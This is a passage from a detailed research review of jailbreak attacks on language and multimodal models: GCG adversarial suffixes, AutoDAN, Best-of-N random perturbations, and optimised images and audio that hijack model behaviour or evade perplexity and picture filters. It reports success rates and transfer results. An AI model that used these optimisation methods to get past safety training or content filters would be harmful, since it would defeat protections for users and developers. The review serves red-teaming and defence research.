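| Request alone (baseline) | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's most striking numbers come from the last row, where a request counts as broken if any of four suffixes works. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers per suffix and accepted any success, so that column reflects up to 32 attempts per request. The middle row better shows the effect of a single suffix, and its rates are still far above the baseline for every model except Claude 2.

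GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target because, as Zou and colleagues suggested, Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. A suffix made on Vicuna was therefore, in a sense, made on a rough copy of GPT-3.5. The researchers also found that longer optimisation could reduce transfer. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the search, then declined while the loss on the open models stayed low, because the suffix had begun to exploit quirks of those models.

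### How far the suffixes carry

In the main challenge to GCG, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) disputed that its suffixes reliably transfer between models. They used "universal" in this sense in their title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, and largely agreed that one suffix can work for many requests.

They tested 13 open models and reported only the increase over the baseline. Six of the 13 were trained on preferences between answers, using either RLHF or a related method, DPO. Suffixes made with Zou and colleagues' combinations of surrogates transferred to some of the other seven models but hardly at all to these six. The average increase was zero for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. Suffixes did not transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-Chat.

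Attacks often failed even on the models they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on the larger LLaMA-2-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 points, and two of three suffixes optimised on both sizes together obtained no harmful answers from either. These results are hard to reconcile with the 84% in the first table. Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to GPT-4, but they did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, so their version of GCG was not entirely broken.

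Part of the gap comes from scoring. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The version of the list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "I'm sorry" and the word "illegal". With that list, gibberish counts as a success and a harmful answer that contains "illegal" counts as a failure. Meade and colleagues instead scored answers with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify harmful text.

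Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, scored the same answers with both the phrase list and Llama Guard. When they attacked LLaMA-2-Chat 7B with a GCG suffix optimized on that same model, the success rate was 34.0% by the phrase list and 0.6% by Llama Guard. Without any attack, the rates were 16.3% and 0.1%. In this experiment, GCG appears to double the success rate if judged by the phrase list, but to make little difference if judged by Llama Guard.

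The other part is luck and effort. GCG draws its candidates at random, and some runs end with a much better suffix than others. Meade and colleagues argued that GCG can't find transferable suffixes reliably, not that none exist, and they asked researchers to report how many runs they had made. The two papers seem compatible, since Zou and colleagues proved that strong suffixes exist and Meade and colleagues indicated how often an attacker should expect to get one.

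*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) helped explain why some GCG suffixes work on many requests and others on few. It traced GCG's effect to the flow of information from the suffix to the last few tokens before the answer, which belong to the chat format and not to the user's message. The more a suffix dominates what the model computes at those positions, the more requests it works on. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attack's success rate and made the model only slightly less useful.

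### The price of strange text

A GCG suffix looks like debris (fragments of words, punctuation and code), and a filter can detect that. The usual measure of strangeness is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where a language model supplies the probabilities. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones.

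A longer suffix is easier to detect because it raises the perplexity of the whole message. Suppose an ordinary request has 15 tokens and a perplexity of 50, and each suffix token has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With 5 such tokens the whole message has a perplexity of about 190, and with 20 it has about 1,030. But longer strings also tend to work better, as they did with the review classifier, so the attacker has to trade effectiveness against the risk of detection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, gave this as a reason for moving part of the attack into an image, where a text filter can't detect it.

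The other approach is to search for text that reads normally. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a human-written jailbreak, a role-play of the "do anything now" kind, and has a language model produce variants of it. A genetic algorithm then scores each variant by the probability that the target model will begin its reply affirmatively, the same objective as GCG's. It keeps the best variants, swaps sentences between them, and replaces words with near-synonyms that have appeared in high-scoring variants. The algorithm needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

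Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 and had a language model check whether each answer really addressed the request. Here GCG could optimise a separate suffix for each request:

| Attack on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | Perplexity | ASR | ASR with a perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak | 23 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GCG | 1,028 | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 54 | 65.6% | 65.6% |

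The filter rejected any message whose perplexity exceeded a threshold that the researchers set using ordinary harmful requests. It did not block AutoDAN. It stopped GCG completely on this model, but GCG still succeeded 35.2% of the time on Vicuna.

AutoDAN's prompts also appeared to transfer much better than GCG's. Those made on LLaMA-2-Chat worked on Vicuna 70.2% of the time, against 13.5% for GCG's. However, the handwritten jailbreak they started from already worked on Vicuna 33.9% of the time, so the search accounts for roughly half of that success. AutoDAN prompts made on Vicuna worked on LLaMA-2-Chat 6.5% of the time, only 3 points more than the handwritten jailbreak.

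Developers can learn to recognise the story in a fluent prompt. When Chen and colleagues sent AutoDAN prompts to GPT-4 Turbo a few months later, at most 0.07% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.68% for the bare requests. They suspected that OpenAI had trained the model against the well-known role-plays that AutoDAN starts from. GCG's strange suffixes did slightly better, at up to 2.39%. Seven of 27 handwritten tricks beat both methods, and the best reached 5.06%.

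### Sending text jailbreaks to multimodal models

A multimodal model contains a language model, so it should inherit that model's weaknesses. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten open multimodal models in *JailBreakV*. They produced 89,940 jailbreak prompts against eight text-only models, using GCG, handwritten templates, persuasion and convoluted reasoning, and kept the 5,000 that jailbroke the most models. They paired each of these prompts with four images: a blank one, random noise, an unrelated photograph, and a generated image on the prompt's topic.

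The prompts worked. Luo and colleagues state an average success rate of 50.5%, although the rates they list for the individual models average about 56%. The picture made almost no difference:

| Picture sent with the text jailbreak | Average ASR over ten models |
|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 54% |
| Random noise | 57% |
| Blank | 57% |
| Generated image on the topic | 58% |

One exception was the smaller InstructBLIP, on which persuasive prompts succeeded 32.7% of the time with a photograph and 53.5% with noise. But an attacker using text would usually gain little from choosing the picture carefully.

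The underlying language model is a poor predictor of the attack's exact success rate. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of the prompts with Vicuna 7B alone, but on about 61% with LLaVA-1.5 7B and about 29% with InstructBLIP 7B, which are both built on Vicuna. Adding vision changed how these two models handled text and made the attack less effective, perhaps only because they followed long instructions less well.

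Luo and colleagues concluded that text attacks are stronger than image attacks, because no image attack in their benchmark succeeded more than 30% of the time on any model. The comparison favours text, because they kept only the text prompts with proven strength, roughly the best one in eighteen, and did not filter the image attacks in the same way. The image attacks were also all typographic or topical pictures, and none used optimised noise. The benchmark does show that protecting only the image input would leave these models highly vulnerable to text attacks.

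Chen and colleagues sent their text attacks to text-only models and GPT-4 Turbo, and only their image attacks to multimodal models, although they are sometimes read as having compared the two inputs on GPT-4V. The images of Qi and colleagues, optimised on MiniGPT-4, raised that model's rate of harmful answers to 1,445 harmful questions from 9.7% to as much as 36.0%. They changed the rate on four other open models by at most 3 percentage points in either direction. GPT-4V gave harmful answers to at most 0.07% of the questions under any image attack, including a typographic one. OpenAI's models were much harder to attack through either input than most open models, and the experiment can't show which input was weaker.

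### Ten thousand random tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that, unlike GCG and AutoDAN, needs no information from inside the model. A program takes a harmful request, randomly scrambles letters inside words, changes capitals and alters a few characters, then sends the result. If the model refuses, the program generates a new random version without using the results of earlier attempts, up to N times.

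With up to 10,000 tries for each of 159 requests, the attack succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single try with the unaltered request succeeded for 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. People reviewed every answer that the automatic judge flagged. This review matters because a judge with even a small error rate would make a mistake somewhere in 10,000 answers. On GPT-4o, 100 tries per request cost $9 in total and succeeded for half of the requests.

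Success grows with the number of tries in a regular way. Hughes and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law:

−ln(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. A curve through those two points (a ≈ 3.2, b ≈ 0.28) gives 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. From the first 1,000 tries, the researchers could predict the final rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across models and types of input. A developer can therefore estimate the danger from a patient attacker without running the whole attack.

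The curve is much flatter than it would be if all requests were equally hard. In that case, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply more than 99% after 1,000. Some requests must be far harder than others, and Hughes and colleagues found that the hard ones were mostly the same across models.

Random spelling changes make the attack succeed more often than repetition alone. A model that samples its answers will sometimes answer a request it would usually refuse, so the researchers also sent the unaltered requests 500 times for comparison. The altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often. When the researchers resent a successful text, however, it worked again only about 30% of the time. A misspelling usually just raises the chance of an unlikely answer, whereas a GCG suffix changes which answer is likely.

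The same procedure works on other inputs. For images, the program writes the request into a picture and varies the font, size, colour and position, so the attack is typographic. For audio, it varies the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request and adds background sounds. With up to 7,200 tries:

| Model | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Realtime version for audio) | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | not supported |
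| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 71% |

Image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model. GPT-4o, for instance, complied with 87% of the requests as text after the same number of tries. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate for audio was 10 percentage points higher than for text. All these rates count a request as a success if any of thousands of attempts worked, so they aren't comparable to GCG's rates for a single suffix. The repetition is also a weakness, because a company should easily notice thousands of garbled versions of one dangerous request, at least if they come from one account.

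### Newer models

By 2026, models differed widely in how often they complied with harmful requests. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 272 such requests to 16 multimodal models. Each request appeared in six handwritten framings, with five kinds of picture, and with the instruction either typed or drawn into an image, for a total of 16,320 inputs per model. GPT-5 complied with 2.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 9.0% and GLM-4.6V with 78.4%. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own score calls for some caution, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

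The wording used to frame the instruction changed the success rate by up to 91 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL 7B and up to 9 on GPT-5. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and drawn ones 40.6%. Most of this difference remained after Wang and colleagues excluded the cases in which a model had misread the picture.

They also repeated the test of meaningless pictures. Compared with no image at all, random noise added 0.8 points, a nature photograph 0.7 and a blank picture 2.2, which agrees with JailBreakV. Pictures that suited the request added between 8 and 13 points, and forged-looking authorisation documents added the most. JailBreakV's topical images had almost no effect, possibly because its prompts were already so strong that a picture could add little.

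None of the six framings came from an optimiser, so GPT-5's low score shows that it resists familiar tricks, but not that it would resist a search aimed at it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also refused more than 99% of plain requests before Hughes and colleagues tried each one ten thousand times.

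## Late 2023 to 2025: different targets for the image perturbation

After June 2023, most researchers who attacked the image input still used gradient descent on pixels but changed its target. Qi and colleagues had optimised an image to make a corpus of insults more probable. Later groups optimised images to make the model begin its response by agreeing to the request, to reproduce the effect of a written instruction, or to feed the language model particular vectors. The target determines how much of the model the attacker needs access to, how long the search takes and how many requests one image works for.

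### An affirmative opening for every request

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, applied the same target to pixels. They paired each harmful request qᵢ with an affirmative opening aᵢ and searched for one image that makes all the openings probable:

x* = argmax over x of Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, x)

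Niu and colleagues let the image x take any valid pixel values, optimised it on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 92% of the test requests, both for MiniGPT-v2 and for a version of MiniGPT-4 built around LLaMA-2. Images optimised for a single request did worse, succeeding on that request about 77% of the time. The researchers inferred that harmful requests are closely related, so optimising on several helps with each. An image made for one request may also overfit to the wording of one opening.

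They counted an answer as a success even if it only rephrased the request, or if it mixed a partial answer with a description of the picture, so the share of useful answers was probably below 92%.

In a harder test, they looked for one small perturbation that would work on any picture of a given topic. For each of eight topics, they optimised a perturbation on 25 requests and 10 pictures, then tested it on 5 new requests and 10 new pictures. Success rates ranged from 0% to 38%, averaging about 12% on MiniGPT-4 and 15% on MiniGPT-v2. Even on the requests and pictures used in the search, the averages were only 33% and 37%. The attack is much easier when the attacker can choose the picture.

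Niu and colleagues also reported that their images transfer to other models. Later researchers disputed this. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes existing gradient-based image attacks as overfitted to a single surrogate model.

### From an image back to a suffix

The first image attacks had not shown whether the vectors produced by a successful image have any counterpart in text. Niu and colleagues tested this by converting images into text suffixes. They attached a visual encoder to LLaMA-2, optimised an image against the combined model and recorded the vectors it produced. For each vector, they found the nearest tokens in the embedding table. They then drew random sequences from these tokens and appended them to requests sent to LLaMA-2 without the encoder.

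One random sequence worked on 33.8% of new requests. When researchers tried several sequences per request and counted any success, the rate was 86% with 5 sequences and 93% with 20. GCG's rate was 84%, and the researchers concluded that their method was better and far more efficient. But they were comparing up to 20 attempts with one suffix, and their efficiency estimate left out the image search. With a 33.8% success rate per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 87% of the time, almost exactly the measured 86%, so most of the gain comes from repetition.

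The 33.8% is the more interesting result because the jailbreak still partly worked, even though replacing each image vector with a nearby word changes the vector considerably. Typed text can therefore exploit at least some of the weaknesses in LLaMA-2 that images exploit.

### Images that imitate a behaviour

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, had already described a more general target. They defined a behaviour B as a rule that gives the desired output for every text c a user might type, and looked for the image that makes the model follow it:

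x* = argmin over x of Σ_c L(M(x, c), B(c))

M(x, c) is the model's output for image x and text c, and L measures how far it is from the desired output. The desired behaviour can be as simple as always printing one fixed sentence, or it can be whatever the model does when given a certain written prompt. To copy a prompt's effect, the attacker runs the model with the prompt, records the probabilities of the next tokens, and optimises the image so that the model reproduces them without the prompt. The attacker uses probabilities because most questions have the same answer with or without the prompt, so the text of the answers alone would provide very little information for optimising the image.

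For example, Bailey and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to believe the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Given the resulting image, the model repeated this claim and also named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

For jailbreaks, the ideal behaviour would be that of the same language model before RLHF. An attacker may not have that version, so the researchers used affirmative openings instead, which makes this part of their method essentially the same as the one Niu and colleagues published later. They attacked a LLaVA model built around LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and read the answers to 100 new requests themselves. The Eiffel Tower test had 20 questions:

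| Budget | Jailbreak | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not tested | 70% |
| Unrestricted | 64% | 85% |

The jailbreak went from almost useless to highly effective as the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 4/255. The false belief needed a limit many times larger. A plausible reason is that a safety-trained model can still comply, so the jailbreak image only has to make compliance more likely than refusal, whereas the other image has to supply the tower's false location.

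Removing the limit made the jailbreak less effective. Bailey and colleagues suspected that the unrestricted image had overfitted, because in the failed attempts the model produced the affirmative opening exactly and then didn't answer the question. Niu and colleagues would have counted some such answers as successes, which may partly explain why their own unrestricted image scored 92%.

The researchers also ran GCG on the same model, with 32 tokens. It succeeded on 82% of the harmful requests, but it made the model produce an exact sentence only 13.5% of the time and never made it leak the user's text in a set format. They concluded that images are the stronger means of attack. The evidence for this is strong for precise control over the output but weaker for jailbreaks. The best images succeeded on 10 more requests in 100 than GCG, and GCG beat both the unrestricted image and the one at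 4/255.

### Matching the vector of a harmful picture

All the attacks so far need gradients from the whole model. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, needed only the visual encoder E. They took a picture h of something harmful, such as a weapon, and altered a harmless picture until the encoder gave both nearly the same vector:

x* = argmin over x of ‖E(x) − E(h)‖₂

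The attacker then uploads x with a vague question about how to make the thing shown, so the text contains nothing to refuse. The language model takes the subject from the image and the task from the text.

In the main experiment, three volunteers labelled 6,400 answers without seeing the inputs. The target was one of four kinds:

| Target for the image's vector | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
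| Harmful words, through CLIP's text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of the words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The attacks in the first row failed because of the modality gap. CLIP matches pictures with their captions, but it places pictures and texts in separate regions of its vector space. An image pushed towards the text region ends up unlike any real picture, and the language model can't interpret it. Shayegani and colleagues attributed LLaMA-Adapter's lower rates to its poor understanding of images, so the lower rates aren't evidence that it is safer.

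Here the optimised noise only hides the harmful subject from people and from filters that inspect the picture. The jailbreak comes from moving that subject out of the text. If the encoder gives the perturbed image x and the harmful image h the same vector, the language model receives the same input for both, so h itself should work just as well. The attack is still unimodal because the optimiser alters only the image, and the attacker writes the vague question by hand.

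The attack also depends on the target using the encoder the attacker has. Most developers now train the encoder further, so two pictures that match in its public version may no longer match in the finished model.

### Writing an instruction in image vectors

Text targets became workable when researchers compared the vectors at a later point in the model. Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Con Instruction*, looked at the image after the connector, where its vectors already have the form the language model expects. They searched for an image whose last N vectors resemble the embeddings of the N tokens in a harmful instruction q:

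x* = argmin over x of D(last N vectors of P(E(x)), emb(q))

As before, P is the connector and emb is the embedding table. D combines the straight-line distance between vectors with their cosine similarity, and the attack rarely worked without both. On one set of requests, the smaller LLaVA gave harmful answers to 1.6% when D used only the distance, 2.6% when it used only the cosine similarity, and 33.2% when it used both.

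The search starts from random noise, and the result still looks like noise to a person. The attacker can send it with no text at all. The researchers also tried adding a handwritten text that puts the request in a hypothetical frame without naming the crime. On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, a request counted as a success if at least one of five replies was harmful:

| Model | Typed request | Optimised input alone | With handwritten text |
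|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 15.6% | 27.5% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.7% | 74.2% | 81.3% |
| InternVL 13B | 8.5% | 30.9% | 53.5% |
| InternVL 34B | 4.3% | 42.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 1.3% | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen-Audio (sound) | 1.2% | 61.4% | 76.2% |

The handwritten text alone can't explain the results in the last column, because combining it with the typed request succeeded only 21.2% of the time on the larger LLaVA.

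That model refused typed requests more reliably than the smaller LLaVA but was much easier to attack through the image, partly because it was better at reading the image. Its replies addressed the hidden instruction in 91.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for the smaller model. But even among the instructions that each model recognised, the larger one complied more often, roughly 81% of the time compared with 64%.

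Geng and colleagues ran the older attacks under the same conditions. On the larger LLaVA, Qi and colleagues' corpus attack scored 35.0%, Niu and colleagues' image 46.4%, and Shayegani and colleagues' method at most 42.7%. The first two use the same image for every request, which is harder than making a new one each time. Without the handwritten text, the new attack scored lower than Niu and colleagues' image on two of the five vision models. On a second set of requests, FigStep, an unoptimised typographic attack, reached 82.6% on the larger LLaVA, 4 points below the new attack's best score. The optimisation is hard to justify for such a small gain unless the attacker needs to get past a filter that reads text in pictures.

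### Access, computation and reach

The four methods differ mainly in how far the gradient has to travel:

| Attack | Gradients pass through | One image works for |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | The whole model | Many requests |
| Bailey and colleagues | The whole model | Many requests |
| Shayegani and colleagues | The encoder | Many questions about one subject |
| Geng and colleagues | The encoder and connector | One request |

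Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours on an A100 data-centre processor for each image that had to produce an exact sentence. Shayegani and colleagues usually finished in 10 to 15 minutes on a T4, a much weaker processor available through Google Colab. Like them, Geng and colleagues avoid computing gradients through the language model, though they need the embedding table as well as the encoder and connector. Both methods require the attacker to repeat the search for each new subject or request, while a universal image takes more computation to make but none to reuse.

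### Bounded noise, patches and unrestricted images

An attacker can combine any of these targets with different limits on the pixels. Besides bounded noise and unrestricted images, the attacker can use a patch, a small region where the pixels can take any value.

Bailey and colleagues tested whether patches could make LLaVA print an exact sentence. A 60-by-60-pixel patch in a fixed place, covering 7% of the image, succeeded 95% of the time, while a 40-by-40 patch never did. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to be 160 by 160 pixels, about half the image, to succeed 98% of the time. The researchers did not try patches for jailbreaks, reasoning that a user who wants to jailbreak a model controls the entire image and has no use for a patch.

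Likewise, hiding the noise matters little when the user is the attacker. But if an assistant reads websites and email for its user, a third party may be able to place an advertisement on a page, which calls for a patch, or persuade the user to share a photograph, which calls for noise that the user won't notice.

Shayegani and colleagues tested images planted by an attacker when the user asked for something harmless, such as a cover letter. LLaVA included the attacker's hidden content in its reply 81% of the time with the most effective kind of target, and LLaMA-Adapter V2 did so 42% of the time. This is hijacking rather than jailbreaking, because the user requested nothing forbidden, but the perturbation works the same way.

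A user who attacks a model may still have to get past an automatic filter, which is a different problem from fooling a person. A small perturbation budget keeps the image looking normal to people, but a program may easily detect faint noise and may miss noise that anyone can see.

### Does a hidden attack work less well?

The evidence suggests that jailbreaks with bounded noise need a minimum amount of noise, and that adding more makes the image look worse without making the attack much more successful. In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) repeated the corpus attack of Qi and colleagues on BLIP-2 with three noise budgets. They measured visible damage with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Raising the budget from 16/255 to 64/255 cut the SSIM from 0.60 to 0.13, while the share of toxic outputs changed only from 62.8% to 61.5%, compared with 33.7% for the clean image.

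Mia and Amini then replaced the fixed budget with a penalty. Their attack minimises

MSE(x, x₀) + c · L(x)

where MSE is the average squared change from the original picture x₀, L is the corpus loss, and c sets the balance between them. The optimiser can then make large changes to a few pixels if they are worth the cost. Toxic outputs rose to 69.2%. The researchers call the result imperceptible, but its SSIM was 0.47, lower than that of the ordinary attack at 16/255, and a second measure of visible difference also ranked it as more altered. The penalty bought more toxicity at the cost of a more visible change.

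Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, argued for a trade-off on theoretical grounds. They treat the attacker's desired response as a choice X from a finite set, which the model has to infer from the text Y₁ and the image Y₂. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how often the model can get it right:

P(failure) ≥ (H(X) − I(X; Y₁, Y₂) − 1) / log₂ |X|

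H(X) is the uncertainty about the response, in bits, I is the information the inputs carry about it, and |X| is the number of possible responses. With 1,730 possible responses, 10 bits of uncertainty and 4 bits of information from the inputs, the attack must fail at least 46% of the time.

The inequality is sound but doesn't account for stealth, so Kao and colleagues add an assumption that an input whose parts are equally random carries less information about the response. They built a detector on this idea, which splits a picture in two and compares how random the pixel values are in each part. It separated images made by HADES, an attack that combines written words with generated pictures, from natural ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors. For their own stealthier attack, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.62. HADES succeeded more often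 on Gemini, at 25% against 17%, but both attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time on GPT-4o.

These experiments are consistent with a trade-off for pictures that contain words or pasted objects. They provide little evidence about optimised noise, which can spread evenly over the whole picture and leave both parts equally random. The researchers acknowledge that many techniques could get past the detector, and they tested it on pictures without ordinary camera noise.

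### Sound

The same methods work on sound because it is also a continuous signal, although Jain and colleagues found only 9 studies of audio among their 65. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) optimised recordings against the audio model SALMONN-7B, using the loss and the 66 sentences from Qi and colleagues. They tested only requests that the model normally refuses. The best recording succeeded on 65% of the requests for hatred of the groups named in those sentences, while inaudible changes reached up to 55% and unoptimised random noise reached 8%. Stricter limits on the noise did not generally reduce success. A speech recogniser inside the model transcribed some of the audible noise as hostile first-person statements, but the transcripts of the hidden versions stayed normal, so a filter on transcripts would miss them. *AudioJailbreak*, by Chen, Song and colleagues (2025),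 considered an attacker who plays a sound just after someone else finishes speaking to an assistant. The attacker doesn't know what the person will say, so one recording has to work after any request, and it has to sound innocent because the person is in the room. The researchers disguised it by speeding up the speech or using music and sound effects. GPT-4o's audio version resisted when the attacker controlled the whole recording, but the added sound succeeded 13% to 34% of the time.

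## 2024: a test of whether attack images carry over between models

Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so most image attacks can reach these models only if images made using an open model also work on them. If attack images transfer well, anyone who can download a model can attack the assistants that most people use, but if they rarely transfer, they mainly threaten open models and the products built on them. In early 2024 the published evidence was mixed.

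### Early signs of transfer

Qi and colleagues tried their images on models other than the one they had attacked, again counting toxic continuations. They made four images on each of three models, one without a budget and three with different budgets. Their main table gives only the strongest image for each pair of models, and the average over all four is less impressive:

| Image made on | Tested on | Ordinary picture | Strongest of four images | Average of four images |
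|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 46.5% | 37.5% |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 34.2% |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.1% |

One of the four images from MiniGPT-4 nearly doubled LLaVA's score, from 9.2% to 17.9%, while the other three scored 12.3%, 11.6% and 6.5%. Attacks transferred well only between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use Vicuna and the same type of visual encoder. LLaVA, built here around LLaMA-2-Chat, used a different language model and a different type of visual encoder. Qi and colleagues nevertheless expected the risk to commercial models to grow, because developers were building models in increasingly standard ways.

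Niu and colleagues made a stronger claim, reporting success rates between 28% and 59% on four other open models with images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 at once. But Bailey and colleagues had optimised images on two models together, for goals other than jailbreaking, and found no transfer. Chen and colleagues had also found almost no transfer from MiniGPT-4 to other models. Chen and colleagues suggested that GPT-4V resisted because these attacks leave the harmful question in plain words, where the model can recognise it whatever the picture contains.

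### More than forty models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, including Bailey, ran a much larger experiment to test whether attack images transfer between models. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025. The team expected the images to transfer, since attack images transfer between classifiers and some of GCG's suffixes had worked on commercial chatbots.

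Earlier researchers had mostly attacked the same few models, many of which had little safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 open models, mainly from the Prismatic collection, whose developers had varied the encoder, the language model and the training data. They added 18 models of their own by combining six recent language models with three encoders. This let them check whether two models that share a part are vulnerable to the same image.

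They optimised each image x on pairs of a harmful request qₙ and an answer rₙ that would really help the person asking:

L(x) = −Σₙ Σₘ log pₘ(rₙ | qₙ, x)

The index m runs over the attacked models. With a single model and short affirmative answers, this is the target Niu and colleagues used. Schaeffer and colleagues tried it with short affirmative answers and with two datasets of fuller answers, the larger with 48,000 training pairs. The images were 512 by 512 pixels and started as either random noise or a photograph. Each search ran for 50,000 steps.

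They measured success in two ways. The first was the loss on requests the search had not used, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently from the target. For the second, Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. A score of 87.5% therefore corresponds to a rating of 4.5, not to compliance with 87.5% of the requests. They also tried two specialised classifiers, LlamaGuard 2 and HarmBench's, but dropped both because the classifiers' labels often differed from the researchers' own.

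### Every attacked model fell, and almost nothing transferred

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 steps, and each image also worked on requests it had not been optimised for. Attacks took no longer on models whose language model had undergone safety training.

None of these images had a clear effect on any other model, even when the models shared an encoder or a language model. The starting picture, the dataset and the presence or absence of safety training made no difference either. This weakens the argument that standardisation makes transfer likely, at least if standardisation means that developers build models from the same parts.

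The usual way to improve transfer is to optimise an image on several models at once, in the hope that whatever works on all of them exploits a shared weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues built three groups of eight models and optimised one image for each group. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Optimising for much longer didn't improve transfer. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss, so the extra seven models hardly constrained the search.

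### Near-copies of the attacked model

The researchers then tested transfer between models that differed in only one detail of their training, where it should be easiest. They started with four models that shared the same CLIP encoder, Vicuna language model and random initial connector weights. One was trained on the instruction data of LLaVA 1.5, and the other three on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image made on the first model raised the scores of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself.

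Additional training on the same data also reduced transfer. The researchers attacked a model after one epoch (one full pass through its training data) and tried the resulting image on later checkpoints of the same model. It worked best at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs and less well at 2. By 3 epochs the score had fallen to about 40%, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack.

In another test, an attack image made on a model trained in one stage had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both had started from the same encoder, language model and connector weights. In one-stage training, developers train the connector and language model together from the start. In two-stage training, which Liu and colleagues used for LLaVA, they train the connector alone first, then both together. The two methods work equally well.

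From this result, Schaeffer and colleagues inferred that the way image information enters the language model plays a critical part in transfer. The first of the two stages doesn't change the language model, so it only gives the connector different weights at the start of joint training. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) later developed an explanation along these lines.

Finally, they tested whether optimising an image on more of the near-copies at once improved transfer. They used nine models: the one-stage model, its two-stage counterpart, four later checkpoints and the three models with extra data. They held out one at a time as the target and optimised an image on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved markedly with more models, and with eight it came close to the highest possible score. The two-stage model was again the exception, because even an image optimised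 on all eight others failed on it.

This method mainly threatens products built on open models, because an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a secret commercial model. If a company trains an open model a little further, an attacker can download the original and train it in different ways to make variants. The checkpoint results suggest that the company's training would weaken an image made on the original alone, but an image made on many variants might still work.

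### Too many ways to succeed

Why should eight models be as easy to attack as one, and why should the result still fail on a ninth? Schaeffer and colleagues conjectured that an image gives the attacker too many degrees of freedom. Like Qi and colleagues, they compared the number of possible images with the number of possible texts, in this case 20-token suffixes from a vocabulary of 160,000:

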